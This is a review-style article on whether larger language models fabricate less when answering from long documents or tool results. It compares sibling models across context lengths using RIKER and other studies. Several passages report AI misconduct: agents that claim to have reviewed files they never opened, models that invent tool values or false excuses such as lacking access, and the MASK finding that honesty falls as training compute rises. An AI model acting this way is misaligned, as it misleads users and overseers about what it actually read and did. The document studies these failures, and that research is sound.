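# Model size and fabrication in long-context reading and tool use

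## What does it mean for a model to stop reading and start inventing?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. Companies use these models to answer questions about long documents, operate other software and review collections of files. In all of these uses, the answer should come from the supplied material. Sometimes the model instead fabricates, which means it produces a plausible figure, name or account of finished work that nothing in the material supports. Larger models tend to answer more questions correctly, but they do not necessarily fabricate less.

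Suppose a company gives a model 200 supplier contracts and asks what termination fee the contract with Harlow Freight sets. The contract sets none, and its clause 14 lets either side leave on 60 days' notice. The model might report what clause 14 provides and add that it contains no fee. This answer is grounded because it rests on the text and would change if someone rewrote the clause. The model might instead abstain by replying that it cannot find a fee. It might also answer "€12,000", which is the fee in another haulier's contract, or "three months' charges", a familiar kind of term that appears in none of the 200 contracts.

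The €12,000 and the three months' charges are both fabrications, because the model presents each as Harlow's fee and Harlow has no fee. The borrowed figure is harder to catch, because anyone who searches the files for it will find it. The model probably made a different mistake in each answer, confusing two documents in one and filling a gap with what such contracts usually contain in the other. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 logged runs of three models and found that they repeatedly substituted a plausible alternative when something named in the task was missing.

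Researchers often call this "hallucination", a term that is too broad. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) repeats a common distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what is true of the world, and faithfulness errors, which concern the supplied text or instructions. Fabrication about the Harlow contract is a faithfulness error.

A correct answer can also be ungrounded. If the Harlow contract did set a fee of three months' charges, a model that answered from habit would be right without having used the contract. This happens often when the questions concern well-known facts. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), three models correctly answered upwards of 35% of questions from HotpotQA, which require several pieces of evidence, when the supplied passages were not enough to settle the answer. The paper attributes most of this to what the models remembered from training.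 Tests of reading therefore work better with made-up companies and people, because a model can't remember anything about them.

### Tokens, parameters and agents

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text a model has when it answers, including instructions, documents, tool results and its own earlier output. If the 200 contracts are about 1,000 tokens each, together they make a context of about 200,000 tokens, usually written 200K.

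A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it has a total count and a much smaller active count. The name Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B gives both, 480 billion in total and 35 billion active. The choice of count can change how models compare. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters in total, is nearly the same size as the company's older Llama 3.1 405B. But the older model is dense, so it has more than twenty times as many active parameters as Maverick, which has 17 billion.

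The clearest evidence about size comes from siblings, which are models of known and different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. When a developer keeps its parameter counts private, the closest substitute is a model's tier, meaning its place as the small, middle or large model in a commercial range. Anthropic's range includes Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as luna, terra and sol. Tiers are weaker evidence because a higher-tier model probably has more parameters, but its developer may also have trained it differently. Comparisons of unrelated models are weaker still, because almost everything else changes along with the parameter count.

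In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers, when it abstains and how it uses tools, and can change how often it fabricates without changing its parameter count. For example, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward during post-training for replying "I don't know" when uncertain cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So a large model that abstains well may do so because of its size, its post-training or both.

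An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop. The model writes a request, for instance to open a file. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next request or its final answer. Each of Roig's 900 runs allowed up to 20 such rounds, with one tool call per round.

"Reading" means slightly different things in these settings. When all 200 contracts are in the context, the model processes every token and cannot skip a page, so it stops reading only in the sense that its answer no longer depends on the page. An agent has to fetch each contract, so the word is closer to literal there. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts content as read only if a tool call brought it into the agent's context.

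### Accuracy and honesty

An answer is accurate if it is right, and honest if it fairly represents what the model read and what it knows. A model that finds the notice period in the Harlow contract but mistakenly reports 60 days as 90 is inaccurate but not dishonest. If an agent says it has reviewed all 200 contracts but never opened Harlow's, it misleads its user even if the fee it gives for Harlow happens to be accurate.

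Refusals can mislead too. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank-balance tool that returns a garbled string instead of a number. The model could report that the value was unreadable, pass the string on with a warning, or invent a balance of $4,182.30. It could also invent an excuse by saying it has no access to account balances, when the tool provides that access.

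*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately, using 1,500 test cases. It first puts a model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate a fact, and records its statement. It then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the truth, and honesty is whether the statement matches the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These results show that a more accurate model is not necessarily more honest. They do not show that larger models invent details such as termination fees when reading a long document, because the test used an incentive to lie instead of a long document, computation is only a rough proxy for size, and the models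 came from only five families.

MASK depends on a notion of belief, and its definition of lying also requires an intent to make somebody accept the falsehood. A tester can identify fabrication without establishing either, but needs a reliable record to check against. For example, a tester who knows that the Harlow contract contains no fee can mark "€12,000" as unsupported. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) creates such a record by filling a database with fictional facts and then generating documents from it, so the correct answers are known in advance. Some of the questions concern people or clauses that the documents lack, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. For agents, the tester can check the log of tool calls to see whether an agent opened the files that its report describes as reviewed.

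The fabrication rate is the share of such unanswerable questions to which a model gives a specific answer. A model that abstained on everything would score a perfect 0% and be useless, so the rate should be read alongside grounding accuracy, the share of answerable questions that the model gets right. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models. At 32K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.95% of the answerable questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53.04% of the unanswerable ones.

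Accuracy scores don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, because both count as misses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The two had similar accuracy, with the older o4-mini answering 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

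### What puts a task under pressure

"Task pressure" here means anything in a task that makes an unsupported answer more likely. It has at least four parts: the length of the context, the number of items to cover, missing or broken inputs, and a demand for a complete answer.

Length and number of items usually increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Roig's 2025 test, the 32K collection held 110 documents and the 200K collection held 637, while the number of leases rose from 10 to 60. A model at 200K therefore had more text to read and six times as many leases from which to take a wrong figure. A single 200K-token contract would add length without adding leases. Smyth and colleagues instead gave agents many files to review but kept each collection small enough to fit in every tested model's context, so lack of room could not explain why an agent left a file unopened.

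Models seem more likely to invent an answer when the page gives part of it than when the page has nothing on the question. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that have nothing on the question with pages that give only the broad category of the answer, as if a medical note recorded bacterial pneumonia without naming the bacterium. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions with the first kind of page and on 55.3% with the second, and two other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed similar drops. In the contract case, the riskier document would be one whose termination clause refers to "the applicable fee" without giving the amount.

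Tool failures differ in a similar way. Sethi and colleagues call a failure signalled when the tool returns an error status, and unsignalled when it returns a success status but nothing usable. The model they studied most closely, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly always reported signalled failures honestly. It did worse when it had to notice for itself that the result was empty or garbled.

A prompt can include a demand for a complete answer. Under a neutral prompt, 10.17% of that model's responses either asserted a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was 24.67% under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. The CrewAI prompt has the firmest demand for a final answer of those the researchers tried. The comparison is only suggestive, because the CrewAI trials followed a somewhat different procedure and because the rate fell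 slightly, from 14.10% to 12.06%, when the researchers strengthened their own prompt's instruction to rely on the tool's output.

The demand can also come from the way developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is better than abstaining however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing is better than abstaining only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a 3-point penalty. Most popular benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, and developers choose and tune their models by those scores, so a model may already be disposed to guess before it is given the Harlow contract.

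### Three ways size could help

Models rarely switch from reading to inventing at an identifiable point. A model that fabricates on 7% of unanswerable questions at one length and 14% at another still answers most of them properly at both. In Roig's 2026 study, fabrication usually rose with length in this way. Llama 4 Maverick's rate, for example, went from 28.67% at 32K to 38.82% at 128K and 43.29% at 200K. Z.ai's GLM 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions. GLM 4.6 went from 7.04% to 13.75% and then to 71.62% at the same lengths, which does look like a collapse somewhere past 128K. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less at 128K than at 32K, but its overall accuracy also fell, so it is unlikely to have been reading better. With agents, a literal switching point is sometimes visible, because the log shows the last file the agent opened before it wrote its report.

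If the fabrication rate climbs with context length, a larger model could do better by fabricating less at every length, or by having a rate that climbs more slowly. It could also have a longer crossing length, the length at which its rate first passes some tolerance, say 10%. People who say that a big model "holds out longer" usually mean that it has a longer crossing length, which is easy to mistake for a slower climb.

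In an invented example, a small model fabricates on 10% of unanswerable questions at 32K tokens and a large one on 4%, and both rates rise by 5 percentage points with each doubling of length. With a tolerance of 10%, the small model reaches the limit at 32K. The large model has 6 points to go, which takes 6/5 = 1.2 doublings, so it reaches the limit at 32K × 2^1.2, or about 74K. That is more than twice the small model's length, even though each doubling adds the same number of points to both rates. In general, a model that starts at a% at 32K and rises b points per doubling reaches a tolerance of t% at 32K × 2^((t − a)/b).

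The table adds a second invented large model, which starts no better than the small one but climbs half as fast.

| Invented model | Rate at 32K | Rise per doubling | Rate at 128K | Reaches 10% at | Reaches 20% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5 points | 20% | 32K | 128K |
| Large, lower start | 4% | 5 points | 14% | 74K | 294K |
| Large, slower rise | 10% | 2.5 points | 15% | 32K | 512K |

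At a tolerance of 10%, the large model with the slower rise appears to gain nothing from its size. At 20%, it stays within tolerance at far longer lengths than either of the others. A single crossing length can therefore mislead in either direction, and distinguishing a lower start from a slower rise requires measuring both models at two or more lengths. Ratios also mislead, because the large model with the lower start fabricates 40% as often as the small one at 32K and 70% as often at 128K, although the gap stays at 6 percentage points.

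Larger models might also fabricate more. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the context is insufficient, whereas small models abstain or err even when it is sufficient. If that pattern held for long documents, a larger model would find more of the fees in a document but also invent more fees.

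## At the same document length, do larger models fabricate less?

Larger models usually fabricate less, but the benefit is uneven. In March 2026, Roig reported on 35 models answering questions about roughly 32,000 tokens of documents. In most families the larger model fabricated less, and much of the improvement was among the small models. Alibaba's Qwen3 fabricated about half as often with 8 billion parameters as with 4 billion, but no less often with 32 billion than with 14 billion. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 70B model fabricated more often than the 8B.

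### How the RIKER test works

Roig's method, RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), starts with the correct answers and then generates the documents. Most document tests start with existing documents, which people have to read to establish the correct answers.

First, a program fills a database with invented facts. For a set of leases, the database holds the landlords, tenants, rents and dates, and which optional clauses each lease contains or omits. The program draws names from shared pools, so the agent who closed a lease also wrote the field report about it and has an evaluation in the personnel files. If the program invented each document separately, two files could name different managers for the same department, and questions that draw on several documents would have no reliable answer.

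Templates then turn the database entries into leases, field reports and staff evaluations, varying the tone, section order and standard wording. No language model writes any of the text, which avoids the biases that some models have towards text they generated.

The program then writes questions from the same database. Suppose one invented lease has a tenant called Ana Velde, a rent of €2,400 a month and no pet clause. A question about her rent can be answered from the lease, but the correct reply to one about her pet deposit is "N/A" because the field is missing. The termination fee in the Harlow contract would also be a missing field. The program also writes questions about names from the unused part of the pool, such as how much rent Tomas Brandl pays. His name looks like the others but appears in no document, so the correct reply is "Unknown" and any figure is a fabrication.

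Each question specifies the form of the answer, and a program checks the reply against the database, so the same reply always gets the same mark. Roig calculates the fabrication rate from questions about missing people and missing fields, and grounding accuracy from questions that a single document answers. The single-document questions range from asking for a rent stated outright to asking for a lease term that the model has to work out from two dates. Roig also asks questions that combine several documents, such as the total rent a landlord collects, but reports those separately because a model can get a total wrong by overlooking a lease or adding badly, without inventing anything.

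### The 2026 study and its limits

The March 2026 study tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. They processed about 172 billion tokens in more than 4,000 runs. Roig ran every model at four temperatures, the highest being 1.0, eight times each. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. He also used three makes of chip, which made little difference to the results.

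All the models at 32K faced the same kind of documents and questions, so the study is the best available test of size at a fixed length. But Roig, its only author, works at a company, Kamiwaza AI, and nobody has yet repeated the work with a different method. The documents are all in English and come from templates, so the rates may not carry over to real contracts. Roig tested only open models, all from 2025 or earlier.

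The rates below are also best cases, because Roig took each model's lowest fabrication rate across all temperatures and chips. A company using the model wouldn't know in advance which temperature would give that rate, and picking the lowest of several noisy measurements makes every model look a little better than it is.

Qwen3 235B fabricated on 24.01% of the relevant questions on one server and 21.63% on another with identical chips. Its rate also varied with the choice of questions, from 11.2% to 18.5% across four sets that Roig wrote about a single 128K collection for his December 2025 paper. A difference of two or three percentage points between models in the same family is therefore weak evidence that one fabricates less than the other.

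### Siblings at 32K tokens

A smaller test in the December 2025 paper, at the same document length, offers a partial check on the 2026 results. Only about 11 of its 110 questions concerned missing people or fields, so one question could move a model's rate by about nine points. Roig ran the test only at temperature 0.4, so the rates are not the best of several temperatures. For mixture-of-experts models, the table gives active parameters in brackets.

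| Siblings, by total parameters | Fabrication rate, 2026 (best case) | Fabrication rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 57.44%, 27.48%, 20.63%, 21.03% | 54.5%, 30.7%, 28.4%, 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 32B, 72B | 25.60%, 21.43%, 21.43% | 46.6%, 18.2%, 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | 39.98%, 49.50%, 26.51% | 62.5%, 39.8%, 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | 47.35%, 42.29% | 45.5%, 37.5% |
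| Llama 4 Scout 109B (17B), Maverick 400B (17B) | 44.44%, 28.08% | 53.4%, 28.4% |
| GLM 4.5 Air 106B (12B), GLM 4.5 355B (32B) | 3.37%, 1.19% | 6.8%, 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B (3B), 480B (35B) | 40.18%, 12.20% | 68.2%, 6.8% |
| Granite 4.0 H Micro 3B, Tiny 7B (1B), Small 32B (9B) | 52.58%, 78.27%, 43.06% | 81.8%, 93.2%, 59.1% |

Size helps most clearly in the Qwen3 Coder pair. The larger model has 16 times the total parameters and about 12 times the active parameters, and it fabricated less than a third as often in 2026. Maverick beat Scout by 16 points. GLM 4.5 also did better than its smaller version, but both fabricated so rarely that the gap is about as large as the noise between two servers.

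In the Qwen3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the reduction in fabrication levels off as models get larger. Nearly all of Qwen3's improvement came between 4B and 14B, and the 2025 test has the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 gained about four points between 14B and 32B, then nothing between 32B and 72B. The larger models did keep getting better at finding facts that were in the documents. At each model's most accurate setting, grounding accuracy rose from 82.84% to 90.87% between Qwen3 14B and 32B, and from 88.29% to 94.44% between Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B. Grounding accuracy alone would therefore overstate how much the extra parameters improved overall reliability.

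In two families, a larger model fabricated more than a smaller one. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny has more than twice the total parameters of Micro but fabricated far more. Tiny uses only about 1 billion parameters for each token, while Micro is dense and uses all 3 billion, so the results would fit the expected pattern if active parameters are what matters. The updated Qwen3 models that Alibaba released in July and August 2025 also fit that pattern. The 30B model, with 3 billion active parameters, fabricated on 36.11% of the questions, the dense 4B on 25.30%, and the 235B, with 22 billion active, on 19.84%.

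Active parameters can't explain all of this, though. Scout and Maverick both use 17 billion per token, but Maverick fabricated much less. Qwen3 Next 80B, which has a newer design and only 3 billion active parameters, had a fabrication rate of just 7.04%.

The evidence for the Llama 3.1 reversal is weaker than for the Granite one. The 70B model's fabrication rate was about ten points higher than the 8B's in the 2026 test, but about 23 points lower in the 2025 test. The 2026 test had many more questions, so it deserves more weight, but another test would be needed to establish that the 70B is worse. The 405B model had the lowest rate of the three in both tests.

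Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. The differences between families are large. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 4 Scout have almost the same total size, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated on 3.37% of the questions and Llama 4 Scout on 44.44%. However, Roig bases the conclusion partly on the claim that Llama 3.1 405B and 8B have similar rates, when the 405B's rate is a third lower. Size can therefore affect fabrication within a family, even if the choice of family matters more.

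### Why the 70B model might fabricate more than the 8B

Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more often than the 8B, but it also correctly answered more of the questions that a document did answer (89.95%, compared with 66.96% for the 8B). A model may have a high fabrication rate because it is poor at telling whether a fact is in the documents, or because it is too ready to answer when it is unsure. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can separate these two causes. Roig did not make this calculation, so the one below is a rough approximation based on his published rates.

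Suppose that for each question, the model has evidence of varying strength that the documents contain the answer. This evidence is stronger on average for answerable questions, but some unanswerable questions have stronger evidence than some answerable ones. The model answers whenever the evidence passes a threshold. A lower threshold makes it answer more questions of both kinds, which raises both grounding accuracy and fabrication.

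The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A model with a d′ of 0 can't tell answerable from unanswerable questions at all, and a higher value means that it can tell them apart more reliably. If the evidence for each sort of question follows a bell curve and both curves have the same width, then

d′ = z(grounding accuracy) − z(fabrication rate)

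where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. For the 8B model, z(0.6696) is 0.44 and z(0.3998) is −0.25, so d′ is 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69.

The next table applies the formula to three model families. Both rates for each model come from the one setting where it was most accurate overall, so the fabrication rates differ slightly from the best cases above.

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication rate | Approximate d′ |
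|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.96% | 39.98% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.95% | 53.04% | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08% | 26.51% | 2.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.16% | 57.44% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.75% | 27.48% | 1.50 |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.84% | 22.42% | 1.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.87% | 21.33% | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 82.94% | 25.79% | 1.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 88.29% | 22.12% | 1.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.44% | 21.43% | 2.38 |

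On this estimate, Llama 3.1 70B distinguishes present facts from absent ones better than the 8B does, but fabricates more because its threshold for answering is lower. The 8B's threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the evidence from an average unanswerable question, while the 70B's is 0.08 below it, so the 70B answers slightly more than half of those questions. With a threshold high enough that it fabricated only as often as the 8B, the 70B would still get about 83% of the answerable questions right, compared with the 8B's 67%. The 405B does better than both smaller models on both measures, so its advantage doesn't depend on this calculation.

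In both Qwen families, d′ keeps rising with model size after the fabrication rate has levelled off. Qwen3 32B has a d′ of 2.13, compared with 1.71 for the 14B, but almost all of the gain is in grounding accuracy. With a higher threshold for answering, the 32B could in principle have fabricated less than the 14B while finding as many facts.

Roig also uses a simpler measure, the gap, which is grounding accuracy plus the fabrication rate, minus 100. Using each model's best rates, the gap is 39.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 21.6 for the 405B. The same sum gives about 7 for the 8B, which would make it the best calibrated of the three. But the gap mostly reflects how readily a model answers. A model with 50% grounding accuracy and a 50% fabrication rate would have a gap of 0, which Roig classes as well calibrated, even though its d′ would also be 0.

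The main weakness of the d′ estimate is that it treats grounding accuracy as the share of answerable questions that a model chose to answer. Some misses were abstentions and others were wrong answers, but the published rates don't separate them. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B got 14.95% of the answerable questions right and fabricated on 47.49% of the unanswerable ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.98. Taken literally, that would mean the model was more likely to answer when the fact was absent than when it was present. It probably just gave wrong answers to many of the answerable questions.

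The same problem affects the Llama 3.1 comparison. If half of each model's misses were wrong answers, counting them as answers would raise d′ to 1.23 for the 8B and 1.57 for the 70B. The 70B would still be ahead, but by less. If nearly all of the 8B's misses were wrong answers and nearly all of the 70B's were abstentions, the order would reverse. Roig has promised to release the raw replies, which would make it possible to count each kind of miss.

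### Faithfulness in summaries

Summarization is a different test, because there is usually no single missing fact that the model should admit it can't find. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. Most were published after January 2025, too late for the tested models to have seen them in training. The researchers divided each novel into 4,000-token sections, and OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the main facts in each section and wrote queries from them. Half of the 814 queries asked about plot and half about deeper meaning.

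For each query, a model received the whole novel and wrote a summary. GPT-4o then compared every sentence of the summary with the part of the novel that the query was based on and marked it as faithful or not. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 91.6% of a sample of 600. The researchers also measured recall, the share of the listed facts that a summary included.

In two of the three pairs, the larger model was clearly more faithful. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.473 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, and the 8B scored 0.365. GPT-4o scored 0.528 and GPT-4o mini 0.420. For Llama, size made more difference on plot than on meaning. At the sentence level, the 405B scored 0.594 on plot and the 8B 0.468, while on meaning they scored 0.602 and 0.560.

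Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models showed a small difference in the opposite direction. The higher-tier Sonnet scored 0.457 and the lower-tier Haiku 0.478, so Sonnet was slightly more likely to get something wrong. It also reported more of what was in the books, with recall of 0.403 against Haiku's 0.370. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B had better grounding but fabricated more than the smaller Llama 3.1 model in Roig's test.

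Deng and colleagues reasonably conclude that size alone does not reliably predict faithfulness, but the larger model does better by about 0.11 in two of their three pairs, and the smaller does better by only 0.02 in the third. Only the Llama models have published parameter counts, so the other two comparisons are between model tiers of undisclosed size.

The scoring also leaves some doubt about the size of these gaps. GPT-4o was both the judge and the highest-scoring model. It checked each sentence against a single stretch of the book, so it could have marked down a true statement that came from another chapter. An unfaithful sentence may be a misreading rather than an invention. Sentences that matched none of the listed facts are the closest thing here to fabrication. On plot queries, most of these sentences were unfaithful even for the larger model, with 24.3% faithful for Llama 3.1 405B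 and 15.1% for the 8B.

Public leaderboards add little to comparisons of models within a family. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes two run by the company Vectara. In one of them, FaithJudge, a language model marks the answers after seeing annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives selected results, including one pair from the same family. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 6.26% and the higher-tier Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.65%, effectively a tie. Vectara has also introduced a harder, private collection of articles meant to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both leaderboards mainly score mistakes in summaries of supplied text, so they don't measure how often a model would make up the fee missing from the Harlow contract.

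### When the passages don't settle the answer

*Sufficient Context*, a 2024 study by researchers at Google and two universities, likewise claims in its abstract that large models tend to answer wrongly when the context is insufficient, while small ones abstain or err even when it is sufficient. The large models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the small ones were Mistral 3 and Gemma 2.

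The researchers called a context sufficient if it supported a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer was wrong. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort the questions on this basis, after it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. They cut the passages off at 6,000 tokens and had a language model mark each reply as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

The detailed results in *Sufficient Context* suggest that larger models fabricate less, although its abstract could be read as saying the opposite. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model in the main comparison, hallucinated much more than the others on two of the three question sets. *Sufficient Context* attributes its better performance on the third, HotpotQA, to shorter passages. Large models made many of their errors where information was missing, but that doesn't mean they made more such errors than a small model would.

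The study is also weak evidence about size because its models came from different developers and are now two years old. Even the large models behaved very differently from each other. When the context was insufficient, Claude abstained more than Gemini or GPT-4o and got fewer questions right, which is what we would expect if it had a higher threshold for answering.

The models also abstained less often when they were given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without passages, but on only 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages often contained the answer. But *Sufficient Context* suggests that having any context may make a model more confident, even when the context doesn't answer the question.

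## As documents grow longer, do larger models hold out longer?

Most models, large and small, fabricate more as documents get longer. The larger of two models in the same family can usually handle longer documents before reaching a given fabrication rate, but mainly because its rate starts lower. In two of the three best-documented pairs, the larger model's rate rose by more percentage points than the smaller one's.

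Few researchers have varied model size and document length together while counting invented answers. The main evidence is again Roig's March 2026 study, which repeated the 32K test at 128K tokens with 26 of the 35 models and at 200K with 11, because the others did not support that much text. Only five models kept fabrication under 10% at 128K, and none did at 200K, even at each model's best temperature.

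### Three pairs of siblings

The table gives best-case rates from the 2026 study, with active parameters in brackets. The last column gives the change over the same lengths in Roig's smaller December 2025 test.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K | Change, 2026 | Change, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B (35B) | 12.20% | 16.88% | 27.52% | +15.3 points | +17.3 points |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B (3B) | 40.18% | 43.82% | 47.21% | +7.0 | −6.4 |
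| Llama 4 Maverick 400B (17B) | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% | +15.2 | +20.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout 109B (17B) | 44.44% | 52.22% | 52.09% | +7.7 | −1.1 |
| GLM 4.5 355B (32B) | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested | +2.0 | +7.9 |
| GLM 4.5 Air 106B (12B) | 3.37% | 12.43% | not tested | +9.1 | +11.1 |

In 2026 the larger model in each pair fabricated less at every length. But Qwen3 Coder 480B's lead over the 30B shrank from 28 points at 32K to 20 at 200K, and Maverick's lead over Scout shrank from 16 points to 9. The larger model's lead grew only in the GLM pair, from 2 points to 9 by 128K.

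Percentage points could be an unfair measure here, because a model that already fabricates on 40% of questions has less room to get worse. The odds of fabrication, the number of fabricated answers per proper abstention, account for this. Between 32K and 200K, the odds grew 2.7-fold for Qwen3 Coder 480B and 1.3-fold for the 30B. They grew 2.0-fold for Maverick and 1.4-fold for Scout. By 128K, they had grown 2.7-fold for GLM 4.5 and 4.1-fold for Air. On both measures, the larger model got worse faster in the Qwen3 Coder and Maverick/Scout pairs.

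In all three pairs, the same sibling's rate rose more in the 2025 test as well. This is weak support, because the test had only about 50 unanswerable questions even at 200K, came from the same author and used the same method. The larger model fabricated less often in every comparison except one at 128K, where Maverick fabricated on 47.1% of the questions and Scout on 45.4%. Some of the rise may come from the extra leases in the longer collections.

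The pattern is less clear in other model families. In the 2026 study, Llama 3.1 405B's lead over the 8B shrank from 13 points at 32K to less than 2 at 128K, because the 405B's rate rose to 30.62% while the 8B's fell to 32.15%. In the 2025 test, the 8B's rate rose instead, to 71.3%, twice the 405B's 35.4%. The 8B also had another problem in the 2026 study, where 14% of its responses at 128K and temperature 0 looped until they hit the output limit.

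Qwen3 Next 80B, with 3 billion active parameters, did best at 200K, though it is not a very large model. Its fabrication rate rose from 7.04% at 32K to 7.99% and then to 10.25% at 200K. Roig suggests that a mixture-of-experts design may help a model cope with long documents. The study can't really test this, because ten of the eleven models at 200K have that design. One of the ten, Qwen3 Coder 30B, has as many active parameters as Qwen3 Next but fabricated more than four times as often.

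### Estimating a crossing length

GLM 4.5 Air passed a 10% fabrication rate somewhere between 32K and 128K. If its rate rose by the same number of points with each doubling of length, the crossing length is

32K × 4^((10 − 3.37)/(12.43 − 3.37)) = 32K × 4^0.73 ≈ 88K

The base is 4 because 128K is four times 32K, and the exponent is the share of the rise completed when the model reached 10%. GLM 4.5 was at 3.19% at 128K, the longest context at which Roig tested it. On this evidence, the larger GLM model holds out longer.

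At a 10% tolerance, the calculation can't separate the models in the other two pairs, because all four had already passed 10% by 32K. At 20%, Qwen3 Coder 480B crosses at about 146K, while the 30B was already over the limit at the shortest length tested. At 45%, Scout crosses at about 35K and Maverick never does. The larger model in each pair stays within the tolerance for longer because it started with a lower rate, even though its rate climbed faster.

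The 88K estimate is also much less precise than it looks. Roig's paper doesn't give the number of unanswerable questions, but nearly all of its fabrication rates match whole-number counts for 126 questions at 32K, 180 at 128K and 233 at 200K, each asked eight times. Repeating a question adds little information about how the model would do on others. If we count each of the 180 questions only once, GLM 4.5 Air's rate at 128K has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. If the true rate is at the top of that range, the crossing length falls to about 62K, and if it is at the bottom, the model hasn't crossed by 128K.

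We are also guessing the shape of the curve between the two measurements. If the rate rose evenly with each added token instead of each doubling, the crossing length would be about 102K. The 2025 rates for the same model, 6.8% at 32K and 17.9% at 128K, put it at about 48K. A sudden jump at 50K or 120K would fit the data equally well. Measuring at a third length would rule out only a few of these curves.

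### Why a 4B model can appear to beat a 235B one

On unanswerable questions, the 235B version of the updated Qwen3 fabricated less often than the 4B at 32K (19.84% against 25.30%) and 128K (22.08% against 29.79%), but more often at 200K (33.15% against 26.02%). Judged by fabrication alone, the small model seems to have held out better at 200K, but its overall accuracy at that length was 51.53%, compared with 69.93% for the 235B.

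A model that finds fewer facts may abstain more often on every kind of question, which would lower its fabrication rate without making it better at noticing that something is missing. To check this, we need its grounding accuracy. The 2026 paper doesn't report that figure at 200K for either model, but the 2025 paper does. The 4B correctly answered 54.3% of the questions answerable from a single document, and the 235B correctly answered 83.5%.

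The 2025 test also casts doubt on the reversal, because the 4B model fabricated more than the 235B model at 200K (33.0% versus 24.5%). Neither result is conclusive. The 2026 difference is 7 points, and with 233 different questions, its margin of error is about 8 points.

If the reversal is real and grounding accuracy was about the same in both years, the 235B would still be the better reader, even on figures that favour the 4B. Its estimated d′, which measures how well a model tells present facts from absent ones, separately from how readily it answers, would be about 1.41, compared with 0.75 for the 4B. If the 235B's threshold for answering were raised until it fabricated only as often as the 4B, it would still get about 78% of the answerable questions right, compared with the 4B's 54%.

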